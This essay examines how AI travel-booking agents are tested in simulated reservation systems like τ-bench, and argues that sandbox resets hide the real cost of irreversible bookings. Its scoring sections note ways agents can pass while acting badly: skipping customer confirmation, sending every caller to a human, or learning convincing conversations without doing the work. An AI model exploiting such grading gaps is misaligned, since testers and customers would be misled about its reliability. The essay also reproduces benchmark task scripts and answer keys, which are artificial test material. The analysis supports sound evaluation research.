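# The assumption that bookings can be undone in simulated tests of AI travel agents

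## How booking agents are tested in simulation

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps. An AI travel agent books flights, hotels or restaurant tables for a customer. The model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into tool calls, which are structured requests to a reservation system. Each call names an operation and includes details such as the flight number, the passenger and the card to charge. The system's reply goes back to the model as text, and the model chooses its next step.

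Many tool calls are reads, which only look something up, such as the seats left on a flight. A write is a tool call that books, changes or cancels something in the reservation system. In a real airline's system, a write can also move money and take a seat off sale.

Developers mostly test booking agents in a sandbox, a simulated reservation system with no real money or seats. One reason is cost. Attempting fifty booking tasks eight times each could mean 400 real purchases, whereas a simulated customer-service conversation in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) cost about 61 cents, with 38 for the agent and 23 for a second model that played the customer. A sandbox also makes tests repeatable. Real fares and seat counts change all day, so two agents tested an hour apart would face different problems, and a difference in their scores would be hard to interpret. Sandbox tests are also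 safer, because cancelling the wrong booking harms no one. After each run, the tester resets the sandbox to its starting state.

After a simulated run, the tester can restore every seat, fare and payment, which a real customer cannot do. This difference may make agents look better in tests than they would with real bookings.

### One run of τ-bench

τ-bench, short for Tool-Agent-User Interaction Benchmark, came out in June 2024. Its maker is Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, and many later tests share its design. It has a shop domain with 115 tasks and an airline domain with 50.

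The airline's database holds 500 users, 300 flights between 20 American cities and 2,000 reservations, all fictional. It lists the seats left and the price in three cabins for each flight and date. For example, flight HAT001 from Philadelphia to New York on 16 May 2024 has 16 seats in basic economy at $87, 10 in economy at $122 and 13 in business at $471. In the simulation, it is always 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024.

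The agent can reach this database only through tools. Six tools change the database by booking a reservation, cancelling it, changing its flights, passengers or bags, or issuing a travel certificate, which is a voucher towards a later fare. Five tools only read from the database, and the remaining two are a calculator and a transfer to a human colleague. Each database tool is an ordinary Python function, so the same call on the same database always has the same result.

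Along with the tools, the agent receives a written policy of a few pages. A reservation can have at most five passengers, and a customer can pay with at most one certificate. Basic economy passengers may not change their flights, but any customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking. Before every change to the booking database, the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes". The tools enforce a few of the policy's rules, for instance by rejecting a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the rules on changes and cancellations itself, because the tools do not check them. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the instructions of GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, its success rate on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

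A second language model, the simulated user, plays the customer from a short script. The script says who the customer is, what they want and what they would accept instead. The agent never sees the script, and the simulated user never sees the agent's tool calls. The benchmark's designers tried to word each script so that the policy allowed only one correct outcome. If a script left out the preferred payment method, the simulated user might choose a gift card in one run and a credit card in the next, and the final databases would differ. The designers therefore tried each script with an agent, read the conversation, and reworded the script until they could find no ambiguity.

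Simulated users also make mistakes. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the sequel to the original benchmark, found that the simulated user in the shop domain had an error rate of 40% and a critical error rate of 12%. These rates fell to 16% and 6% in a new domain where tools constrained what the simulated user could do. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human customers. Simulated users therefore cause some failed runs, and an agent that does well with them may still do worse with people.

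In the conference version of the paper, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) show a run in which a customer holds a ticket to Los Angeles but wants to fly to San Francisco on the same day instead. According to the script, the customer wants the agent to cancel the ticket and book a new one if a change is impossible. When the customer asks for the change, the agent looks up reservation JK9O19 and finds a basic economy ticket created at 6 p.m. on 14 May, 21 hours before the simulated present. The policy rules out changing the flight, but the ticket is less than 24 hours old, so the agent offers to cancel it and book another, and asks whether to go ahead. The agent changes nothing until the customer replies, "In that case just cancel it." It then calls the cancellation tool, which returns the reservation with its status set to "cancelled". To make a new booking, the agent would have to search again,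 summarise the new details and get another "yes".

The 2024 paper also includes a complete example of a booking. A customer named Mia Li wants to fly from New York to Seattle on 20 May in economy, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m., with three bags and no insurance. She wants to use both of her certificates. The agent reads her profile, searches for direct flights and finds only two, at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. It then finds a pair of connecting evening flights through Atlanta for $255. The policy allows one certificate per reservation, so the agent proposes using the larger one, worth $250, and charging the remaining $5 to her credit card. She agrees, and the agent books the flights, which is the only change it makes to the database during the run.

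Grading begins when the simulated user sends a stop signal, which ends the conversation. Each task has a hidden list of the database changes that a correct agent would make. For Mia Li's trip, the list has one entry, the booking just described, with its exact flights and payments. The grading program makes the listed changes to a fresh copy of the database and checks that the result is identical to the database the agent left behind. An agent that found Mia Li the right flights but put the whole $255 on her card would fail. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' AI models, regularly reruns the airline tasks and explains this comparison on its *τ²-Bench* page.

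This is final-state scoring: the grade depends on the state of the database at the end of the run, whatever steps led there. τ-bench adds a check on what the agent told the customer, because some tasks include a question such as how much money a change would save. The reward for a run is the product of the two checks:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}, \qquad r \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database matches the expected one, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information. There is no partial credit. In one run on OpenRouter's page, an agent correctly downgraded five business-class reservations to economy, then told the customer that this saved $14,965. The right figure was $23,553, so the run scored zero.

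Because this method compares databases, no one has to judge a conversation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives that as a reason for using τ-bench in repeated tests. But the method leaves much of the run ungraded. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can break the policy by acting without the customer's "yes" and still earn full marks. In some tasks the correct outcome is a refusal, and an agent passes if it changes nothing, so an agent that sent every caller straight to a human would also pass those tasks.

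The method can also fail an agent for a solution the designers had not foreseen. In Anthropic's tests, its model Claude Opus 4.5 worked out that basic economy passengers may upgrade to a higher cabin, and that passengers in higher cabins may change their flights. It upgraded customers and then changed their flights. The answer key listed a refusal as the correct response, so these runs lowered the model's score, according to an Anthropic document quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*.

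The next run starts from a fresh copy of the database, in which ticket JK9O19 is valid again and still 21 hours old.

### Scores over repeated runs

Both language models generate text partly at random, so an agent can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. Testers therefore run each task several times and report one of two measures.

Programmers who test code-writing models often use pass@k ("pass at k"), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates are

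$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ stands for the average over all tasks and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n.

Suppose an agent tries one task 8 times and succeeds 6 times, and take k = 2. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight attempts. Both attempts succeeded in 15 of those pairs, so pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54. At least one attempt succeeded in 27 of them, so pass@2 is 27/28, or about 0.96. With k = 1, both measures equal the plain success rate of 6/8, or 0.75, which is the figure most leaderboards report.

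Pass^k can distinguish between agents that have the same average success rate. For example, on a benchmark of two tasks, one agent might succeed in 6 of 8 trials on both, while another succeeds in all 8 on one task and 4 of 8 on the other. Both have a success rate of 0.75, but pass^2 is 0.54 for the first agent and 0.61 for the second, because a customer with the task that the second agent always completes can count on it every time.

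For bookings, the choice between the measures depends largely on whether an attempt can be undone. Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, is useful for code because a programmer can generate ten versions of a function, run the tests and throw nine away. It suits bookings less well because a traveller cannot buy ten tickets and erase nine of them. Yao and colleagues make a similar point when they leave out methods in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and tries the task again, because a real agent has "one chance to serve the user".

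### The benchmark in 2026

The scores in the original paper are now out of date. GPT-4o came first, with success rates of 35.2% on the airline tasks and 61.2% on the shop tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

Sierra has extended the benchmark twice since then. τ²-bench, from June 2025, added a telephone-support domain in which the customer also has tools and can, for example, switch off airplane mode when the agent asks. Barres and colleagues kept the 50 airline tasks and the database comparison. *𝜏³-Bench* followed in March 2026. Sierra's announcement describes a banking domain, where the agent must find its rules in 698 documents, and a set of voice tests. In the voice tests, background noise sometimes drowns out a customer's "yes" to a cancellation, and the agent keeps asking for confirmation.

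The same release corrected errors in the older tasks. Such errors were common in the airline domain, where the *Benchmark* page of Princeton University's HAL, a set of public leaderboards for agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the 26 sound tasks gives examples of the faults, such as answer keys with the wrong passenger details and keys that require a cancellation the policy forbids. The best success rate is 58.8% on the full set and, according to Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, 83.1% on the sound tasks. The discarded tasks may also have been harder, but faulty answer keys probably explain a good part of the gap, so older airline scores deserve some suspicion. Newer studies tend to start from corrected tasks, as *SEATauBench* (2026) does in adapting the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages.

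Current models do far better than those of 2024. By May 2026, the strongest routinely scored above 80% on the airline, shop and telephone-support tasks, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* post. The banking tasks were much harder. The leading model, GPT-5.5, solved 37.4% of them, and its pass^4 was 20.6%. On OpenRouter's airline leaderboard, last run on 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 is first with 80.0%, and the top 66 of 141 entries are within eight points of one another.

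Sources disagree about whether the airline tasks can still distinguish between good agents. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* entry, in a database of AI tests, marks τ²-bench as saturated, meaning top scores have little room to rise. OpenRouter, however, says the best models still fail about one airline task in five. It also warns against comparing scores from different sources, because changing the simulated user shifts every agent's results. A difference of two or three points between published airline scores is therefore weak evidence that one agent books better than another.

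The design has spread beyond Sierra. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which applies it to business workflows, again with a simulated user and an expected database that neither the user nor the agent can see. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, explains that ThinkingBox grades agents on the records they leave behind and tests whether they can succeed twenty times in a row. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) includes a travel domain with one tool that holds a flight and another that confirms the booking, and it also measures success by the system's final state.

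## What it takes for a booking to be reversible

The tester can restore ticket JK9O19 by resetting the database, but that does not make the cancellation reversible, because neither the agent nor the customer can reset it.

"Undo" can mean a tester's reset, an agent's change of mind, exact restoration, compensation, or compensation at no cost. Only the last three involve reversing a booking that the agent has really made.

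An agent that changes its mind before acting has nothing to undo. Until the customer agreed to the cancellation, the agent in that run had only proposed it and could have dropped the idea. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish an agent's epistemic state (its context and beliefs) from the world state (whatever its actions have changed outside). Software can always return the epistemic state to an earlier point by deleting the later text, but this doesn't undo a ticket purchase the agent made in the meantime.

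Exact restoration returns everything that matters to how it was before the action, with nothing lost. Compensation is a second action, such as a cancellation, that offsets the first but may leave a cost or a trace. Whatever remains after compensation is the residue, which may be a fee, a lost fare, a lost seat or just a cancelled record. In the strict sense, a booking is reversible only if exact restoration is possible. Researchers in automated planning use much the same definition, as Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, point out. An action $a$, taken in state $s$, is reversible if some sequence of further actions $\pi$ brings $s$ back:

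$$\pi(a(s)) = s$$

Compensation ends in a different state that the customer is willing to accept, and the residue is the difference between that state and $s$.

What travel sellers call free cancellation is compensation at no cost, where the customer gets the whole price back. It can still leave the customer worse off. Suppose an agent buys the wrong flight for $150 when the right one costs $120. The next morning it cancels for a full refund, but the right flight now costs $145, so the mistake has cost the customer $25. In general, the customer's loss in money from cancelling at time $t$ is

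$$L(t) = \big(p - r(t)\big) + \big(q(t) - q(0)\big)$$

where $p$ is the price of the wrong booking, $r(t)$ is the refund after any fee, and $q(t)$ is the price of the right booking, which stood at $q(0)$ when the agent made its mistake. Free cancellation makes the first bracket zero and has no effect on the second. Fares also fall, so a mistake can occasionally save money.

### Three requirements for exact restoration

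*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the prior state must exist, in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The actor must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A tester in a sandbox meets all three conditions, because the tester has a saved copy and full access to the database, and no outsider has acted on the booking. A customer with a real airline booking usually meets only the first, by keeping the confirmation emails. The customer cannot write to the airline's database and can only ask the airline to cancel. The airline is also an outsider that has acted on the booking, by taking the money and removing a seat from sale.

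Read literally, the third requirement makes every real booking irreversible as soon as the supplier accepts it. Waghmare and Sufi soften it with a convention. If an agent deliberately sends content to outsiders, they count the action as irreversible even if the agent can delete the message later. If a change merely triggers a notification, they consider only whether the agent can recover from the change itself. They acknowledge that the boundary between these cases needs clearer guidance, and bookings fall on it because the purpose of reserving a room is to inform the hotel. For bookings, it seems most sensible to disregard the fact that the supplier knows about the booking and to count what the supplier or other customers did because of it.

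Their experiments also show that restoring the starting state can erase other people's changes. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy brought back the original file but erased the colleague's work. In another test, removing a database table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but it also removed a row that someone had since added. An airline that restored yesterday's database to undo one mistaken purchase would also erase every booking made since. This problem does not arise in τ-bench, because only one customer is active during a run.

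Even inside the sandbox, the agent usually can't restore a booking exactly. Kang and colleagues found no airline tool in τ²-bench that exactly undoes another. An agent that cancels a reservation and books the same flights again gets a new reservation number, so they class the rebooking as compensation. The closest to an exception is the tool for changing bags, which they treat as able to undo its own effect on the same reservation.

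### Classes of reversibility

Several groups have sorted agents' actions by how recoverable they are. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, from R0 to R4, and suggest a level of independence for each. An agent may take an R0 action, such as searching for flights, on its own. It may also take an R1 action, such as editing a private draft itinerary with a saved copy, if it tells the user afterwards. For an R2 action, a known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited and knowable cost, and the agent should ask first or stay within a budget the user has approved. Recovering from an R3 action takes a human, an outside process or open-ended effort, such as phoning a hotel to plead for a refund, and the agent should ask every time. It should never take an R4 action without explicit authorisation, because nothing can recall or compensate for the result.

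The other two schemes line up with this one fairly well:

| What the agent can do afterwards | Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to undo | R0, no effect | Idempotent | No label |
| Restore exactly | R1, restorable | Reversible | Exact inverse, or undoes itself under a condition |
| Offset, with some residue | R2, compensable | Compensable | Compensates, with a named type of loss |
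| Recover only with human help or open-ended effort | R3, hard to recover | No separate class | No separate class |
| Neither restore nor offset | R4, irreversible | Irreversible | Uses up a resource, or has an outside effect |

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that can change something, 57% are in the irreversible class (R4) and 15% are in the restorable class (R1). The two researchers made these draft judgements with AI assistance. They rated each tool by its broadest possible effect unless a specific rule applied, so the counts probably overstate how often agents do something irreversible in practice.

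Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, rated 148 of them and left two undecided for lack of evidence. The ratings matched the registry's for 75 of the 148 tools (50.7%), were higher for 67 and were lower for six.

Neither set of ratings is known to be correct, so a match rate of about half doesn't mean the registry is right half the time. Sufi, a coauthor of the registry, approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them, and at least one of the AI's proposals contained an outright error. Many of the disagreements came from different assumptions, for example about whether an outsider would see the change or who could reverse it. The sample also overrepresents R1 and R2, where disagreement was most common, because it includes every tool in those classes but only about a tenth of the tools in R0. If each class counted in proportion to its share of the registry, the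 same ratings would match about 74% of the time.

Of the 31 tools that the registry lists as restorable, Sufi kept one in that class, moved 15 to compensable and placed the other 15 even higher. By comparison, Sufi agreed with the registry on 28 of the 34 tools sampled from R0 and 30 of the 34 sampled from R4. One assisted review is weak evidence, but it suggests that claims of exact restoration are the most likely to fail a second review.

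Zhai and colleagues give "booked ticket → cancel with fee" as an example of a compensable action. They trace the idea to the "saga" pattern in databases, described by Garcia-Molina and Salem in 1987, in which each step of a long transaction is paired with another that offsets it. They argue that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensating for it. Their proof relies on this cost being above zero by definition, but their definition of compensable actions doesn't require that. A ticket with free cancellation, for example, has no exact inverse and no fee. The argument works for bookings only if "cost" includes things like a lost seat or the trouble of cancelling.

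The flags that toolmakers attach to their own tools are cruder than any of these schemes. Under the Model Context Protocol, a toolmaker can mark a tool as read-only, as destructive, or as reaching the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated those flags into their classes for 481 tools, and no combination of flags produced R2. Developers therefore have no standard flag for an action that the agent can cancel for a fee, as is usual with travel.

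### What the law and the terms of sale allow

The cost of cancelling depends mainly on the law and on the terms of the particular sale. In the United States, a federal regulation (eCFR, *Customer Service Plan*) protects customers who reserve a flight a week or more before departure. For at least 24 hours after the reservation, the airline must either hold it at the quoted fare without payment or let the customer cancel without penalty. The rule would not cover someone who bought a ticket on 15 May for a flight on 16 May, although an airline can be more generous, as the fictional airline in τ-bench is.

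According to the US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket* page, airlines have to offer only one of the two options and can choose which. They do not have to make changes for free, even to correct a misspelled name, so a customer with the wrong date may do better to cancel and buy again. The department adds that ticket prices can change quickly in the meantime.

The rule also does not apply to tickets bought through online travel agencies or other third parties. Whether an AI agent has a legal right to the 24 hours can therefore depend on where it buys the ticket, even for the same seat on the same flight. Large agencies such as Priceline and Expedia typically offer 24-hour cancellation anyway, while smaller ones generally do not, according to Thrifty Traveler, a travel site. The rule does cover the cheapest fares, including basic economy, and foreign airlines' flights to and from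 the United States, according to Daily Passport, another travel site.

A refund that is due can take a while to arrive. Airlines and ticket agents have seven business days to refund a credit card and 20 calendar days for other forms of payment, according to the US Department of Transportation (2024). (The department's page for ticket buyers gives 20 business days for cash and cheques, which does not match its own refund rule.)

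*DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026), by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, describes three moves in July 2026 to loosen the rules on airlines. None of them changes the 24-hour requirement, but the firm expects more consumer protections to come under review.

Outside that period, refunds depend on the fare. Some tickets are fully refundable at any time before departure, and others are non-refundable from the second day. Basic economy and other discounted fares generally have the strictest terms, while first and business class fares have the loosest.

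Someone who buys online normally has 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason, under Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011). But Article 16 removes that right for several services, including accommodation, car rental, catering and leisure activities, if the contract sets a specific date or period. The exclusion therefore covers hotel rooms and probably most prepaid restaurant bookings.

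Flights fall outside the right of withdrawal for a different reason. A consultation submission from Ireland's Commission for Communications Regulation lists passenger transport among the sectors to which all or most of the directive does not apply. The result for the traveller is the same, and the European Parliament's *Exceptions to the withdrawal right* lists both airline tickets and hotel bookings as exempt.

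The travel trade has defended such exemptions by arguing that its products are perishable. Dolan, in *Collective Commentary about the New Package Travel Directive*, recounts a 2014 dispute over a proposed 14-day right to withdraw from package holidays bought away from the seller's premises. Companies objected that "travel arrangements are perishable goods" whose value keeps changing. A hotel, for example, cannot resell a cancelled room after the night has passed.

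A hotel guest has no general right to withdraw, so whether a booking can be cancelled depends on its terms. Booking.com's guide for developers, *Troubleshoot cancellation failures*, recommends testing free cancellations, cancellations with a fee and bookings that the customer can no longer cancel. Booking.com's system rejects a cancellation if the permitted period has expired or the check-in date has passed. A reservation may also be impossible to cancel for a few minutes after it is made. Hotel cancellations take effect at once, but a car rental cancellation can remain "processing" for up to an hour.

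### The same tool, different bookings

One operation in Booking.com's interface produces all of these outcomes. The company warns that eligibility and fees "can change over time" and tells developers to fetch the latest details before each attempt. An agent cannot tell from the cancellation tool's name whether it can get the money back.

A booking's commit point is the moment after which the customer can no longer withdraw without loss. If an agent buys a non-refundable ticket ten days before departure from a US airline that offers free cancellation instead of a hold, it can cancel one hour later for a full refund. Thirty hours after purchase, the same cancellation call may refund nothing. The commit point for this ticket comes 24 hours after purchase, whereas for a non-refundable hotel room it usually comes at purchase.

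Reversibility therefore belongs to a particular booking, under given terms and at a given time. Zhai and colleagues instead assign a class to each tool in advance. They then define the reversibility ratio of a task as the share of its tools that are either harmless or exactly undoable:

$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{number of idempotent or reversible tools}}{\text{number of tools available for task } T}$$

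The ratio is easy to calculate and shows how much of a toolset is safe to use freely. But it is the same for two agents with the same booking tool, even if one buys flexible fares and the other buys basic economy. The travel scenario treats booking a flight as compensable and paying for it as irreversible, which fits a non-refundable ticket but not a refundable one.

The other two schemes take more account of circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi let a tool's class depend on the details of the call, and their records can include a deadline for undoing the action. Kang and colleagues rebuild a picture of the reservation database at every turn and check conditions against it. They also give each recovery plan the score of its lowest-scoring step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and block the agent's call if that score is below 0.80. The deduction for a compensating step is fixed in advance for each type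 of loss, such as a fare difference, so a $20 difference counts the same as a $200 one.

For airline bookings, even a detailed scheme may add little if the software acts only on broad categories. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 200 recorded airline runs from τ²-bench and found that a gate based on their classes would have stopped to ask permission 332 times. Asking before every write would have produced the same number of stops, apparently because the gate treats R2, R3 and R4 alike and the airline's writes all fell in that range. A customer would have had to approve a fully refundable purchase as often as a non-refundable one.

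### Five hard cases

An agent moves a customer from a morning flight to an evening one by cancelling one refundable ticket and buying another. The cancelled seat was the last on the morning flight, and another traveller buys it within the hour. When the customer asks to switch back, the agent can cancel the evening ticket for a full refund but can't recover the morning seat. This fails the third requirement for exact restoration, since an outsider has acted on the change. Whether the change is compensable depends on the customer's needs. Little is lost if any flight that day would do, but a refund can't make up for missing a wedding that only the morning flight would have reached in time.

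If cancellation is free but the refund takes a week, the reservation system shows the booking as cancelled immediately, while the customer waits for the money. A customer with plenty of credit may hardly notice the delay, but one who paid $280 by debit card from an account holding $300 may be unable to buy the right ticket until the refund arrives. US ticket agents have up to 20 calendar days to refund a debit card payment, according to the eCFR. The cancellation is compensation at no cost only once the money is back, and only if the right ticket has not sold out or become more expensive.

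A cancellation can succeed without compensating for anything, as with a non-refundable hotel room. The hotel can sell the room again, and the guest gets no money back. The loss is limited and known in advance, as R2 requires, but having neither the room nor the money is hardly equivalent to the starting point. If the manager sometimes makes exceptions for guests who telephone, the booking is in R3. Otherwise it is in R4.

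A customer who pays with a travel certificate can lose money even if the airline refunds the full fare. Suppose a customer pays for a $180 flight with a $250 certificate, and the airline's terms allow a certificate to be used only once. The customer loses the remaining $70 at the time of booking. If the agent then cancels and the airline refunds the $180 fare, the customer is still $70 poorer. Kang and colleagues therefore count a single-use certificate as irreversibly consumed, and give that step a score of zero whatever happens to the flight.

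In the last case, an agent reserves a restaurant table and cancels it an hour before dinner. If the restaurant took no deposit and charges no late fee, the customer loses nothing. The restaurant may have turned other diners away, though, and has little time to find new ones. Residue includes the supplier's losses as well as the customer's. If it included only the customer's, this cancellation would count as compensation at no cost, and an agent could reserve tables at three restaurants, cancel two at the last minute and appear to have done no harm.

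## Where benchmarks assume that a booking can be undone

The assumption that an agent can undo a booking can appear in four parts of a benchmark: the tools, the tasks, the scorer and the protocol.

A benchmark's tools build in the assumption that bookings can be undone if cancelling always refunds the full price, or if fares and seats stay the same while the agent corrects a mistake. Its tasks do so if no simulated customer could lose anything through a wrong booking. The scorer, the program that grades a run, does so if an agent can book the wrong flight, cancel it, book the right one and get full marks. The protocol sets out how testers run the benchmark, such as when they reset the sandbox and how many attempts the agent gets. It builds in the assumption if only the best attempt counts.

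A benchmark can be strict in one of these places and lenient in another. For example, a cancellation tool might charge a realistic $50 fee, but the fee would not affect the grade if the scorer only checked that the right ticket existed at the end.

### The airline's rules in τ-bench

The airline domain of τ-bench deserves the closest look because other testers reuse it. A UK Government evaluation suite, for instance, includes the τ²-Bench version. The revised airline policy that Barres and colleagues published with that version lets the agent cancel a reservation in any of four cases: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. Insurance costs $30 per passenger and covers health and weather reasons. Once the customer has flown any part of the trip, the agent must hand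 the case to a human.

Refunds go to the original payment methods within five to seven business days. The policy has no cancellation fee, so a ticket is either refundable or impossible to cancel. It leaves out tickets that the customer can cancel for a fee, which are common in real travel.

Every booking that the agent makes during a run meets the 24-hour condition, because the simulated clock never moves. The agent may therefore cancel its own wrong booking at any point in the run, even a basic economy ticket for the next morning, and it never reaches the commit point. Fares cannot rise, and no other customer can take the last seat on the right flight, while the agent corrects the mistake. For a ticket bought by credit card, both parts of the customer's loss, the unrefunded money and the rise in the price of the right booking, are zero.

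Other mistakes are harder to repair under the same policy:

| The agent's mistake | Repair that the policy allows | What the customer or airline may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Books the wrong flight by credit card | Cancel and book again | Nothing |
| Pays with a certificate worth more than the fare | Cancel, but the unused value is not refundable | The unused value |
| Chooses the wrong cabin | Change the cabin and settle the price difference | Nothing, if fares have not changed |
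| Leaves out insurance on a new booking | Cancel and book again | Nothing |
| Adds an unneeded bag to an old economy reservation | None | $50, if the bag is not free |
| Cancels the wrong reservation | Book the same flights again, if seats remain | The old fare |
| Gives a certificate to a customer who does not qualify | None | The certificate's value |

The bag rule shows why a list of tools is not enough to judge reversibility. Kang and colleagues class the tool for changing bags as able to undo its own effect. But the policy lets customers add checked bags, not remove them, so an agent that follows the rules can't use the tool to undo an added bag. If the customer made the reservation last week, in economy and without insurance, the agent can't cancel and rebook either.

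Issuing a certificate can't be undone either, but for a different reason, which is that the agent has no tool for taking one back. If the customer qualifies, the agent can issue a certificate worth $100 per passenger after a cancelled flight, or $50 per passenger after a delay. A mistaken certificate for a family of four could cost the airline $400.

The cancellation tool checks none of the policy's four conditions. If the agent tries to cancel a month-old economy ticket because the customer has changed plans, the sandbox cancels it without an error message, and the mistake shows up only in the grade. A real booking system such as Booking.com's may refuse a late request.

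### Tasks that turn on a loss

A rule that causes a loss affects scores only if a task triggers it. One of the airline tasks that Barres and colleagues print comes close. A customer named Sophia Silva wants to fly from Chicago to Philadelphia on 26 May with a second passenger, on the same flight that she took on 10 May. She will spend up to $500, and if the price is higher, she wants the agent to book only for her. She will pay only with a single certificate.

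If the agent spends the customer's certificate on a cheaper, wrong flight, she loses the unused value, and a refund of the fare might not cover the flight she wanted. Cancelling would then not put her back where she started. Her script tests whether the agent finds the earlier flight, applies the $500 limit and follows her wishes about payment, and an agent that gets these right the first time never causes the loss.

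Changes are much harder to undo in the shop domain. The agent can change the items in a pending order only once, and after that it can't change them again or cancel the order. If a customer wants to swap two items and the agent submits only one, the other stays as it was. The policy therefore requires the agent to collect every change in one list and remind the customer to check that the list is complete. This rule tests the caution that a non-refundable booking calls for, but the designers left it out of the airline domain.

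In another shop task, a customer named Ivan Hernandez wants to remove an air purifier from an order. If that is impossible, he would cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. An agent that cancels the order before checking the refund can't repair the mistake, because the policy offers no way to reopen a cancelled order.

The designers do recognise that a sandbox run can reach a state that can't be repaired. Barres and colleagues had annotators check 100 airline conversations for errors by the simulated user. The annotators found errors in 47 and judged 13 of them critical, meaning that they made the task impossible to complete. The definition of a critical error includes "causing an irrecoverable state transition" as an example. A simulated customer who says "yes" to the wrong flight could cause such a transition, which would be irrecoverable mostly because of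 the scorer.

### One repaired run, two scorers

In a repaired run, the agent makes a wrong booking, undoes it and ends with the right one. For Mia Li's trip to Seattle, for example, the right booking was the pair of evening flights through Atlanta, paid for with a certificate and her credit card.

Suppose the agent overlooks the simulated user's wish to leave no earlier than 11 a.m. and proposes the 6 a.m. direct flight. She agrees without noticing the hour, and the agent books the flight on her credit card. She then asks when it leaves. The agent sees the mistake and cancels the reservation. After she says "yes" again, it books the evening flights with the right payments.

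Let $D_T$ be the database at the end of the run, $D^*$ the database that the answer key produces, and $b^*$ the right booking. Two possible scorers are

$$r_{\text{exact}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_T = D^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{goal}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } b^* \text{ is in } D_T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The exact scorer, the kind τ-bench uses for its airline tasks, gives this run a zero. The cancellation tool marks a reservation as "cancelled" but leaves it in the database. Mia Li therefore ends with two new reservations, one cancelled and one active, while the answer key produces only the active one. If the sandbox assigns reservation numbers in order, the active reservation's number also differs from the one in the answer key.

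The goal scorer gives the run full marks because the evening flights are booked with the right passenger and payments. It would give the same marks to an agent that booked four wrong flights and cancelled them all before booking the right ones.

The airline in τ-bench has a generous cancellation policy, but a wrong booking normally fails the run whether or not the agent cancels it. This counts against the argument that the benchmark rewards agents for booking first and checking later. The scoring rule is also harsh, because an agent that left Mia Li with two active tickets would get the same zero as the agent that repaired its mistake, although she would much prefer the repair.

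Exact comparison can still miss a mistake because it detects only effects that the database has a field for. Suppose the agent misspells a passenger's name and then corrects it. If the database keeps only the latest name, the final state matches the answer key and the run passes, though correcting the name on a real ticket might cost money.

τ²-Bench offers designers further ways to grade a task. They can attach assertions, which are conditions that the final state must meet, and the telephone-support domain relies on these alone. In one of its tasks, the agent passes if the customer's phone is connected to the network at the end. This is a goal scorer, and it does little harm there because switching airplane mode on and off again costs nothing. Applied to Mia Li's trip, the same method would pass the repaired run.

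Another option, action matching, checks whether every step of the reference solution appears somewhere in the run. It would also pass the repaired run, because the reference solution's only step is booking the evening flights, and the agent eventually did that. Action matching does not penalize the extra booking or the cancellation.

Designers can also write a plain-language condition on the whole conversation, such as "the agent never booked a flight before 11 a.m." This would catch the mistake, but a person or a program has to judge whether the condition holds. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *LOGIGEN* that grades from a language model can be noisy, and that an agent trained on them may learn to produce convincing conversations without reliably making the right changes. They prefer to compare databases. Their objection is weaker if a program checks a log of bookings, since software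 can test a departure time as reliably as a final state.

### Resets and repeated attempts

τ-bench resets its database only between runs, so the agent can't use the reset to retry a booking within a run. The reset's effect across runs depends on how testers combine the results. A failed attempt counts against the agent under pass^k, but under pass@k, which requires only one success, the score can leave out wrong bookings made in failed attempts. Some search methods also use resets within a single task, so that an agent can try an action and then return to an earlier state.

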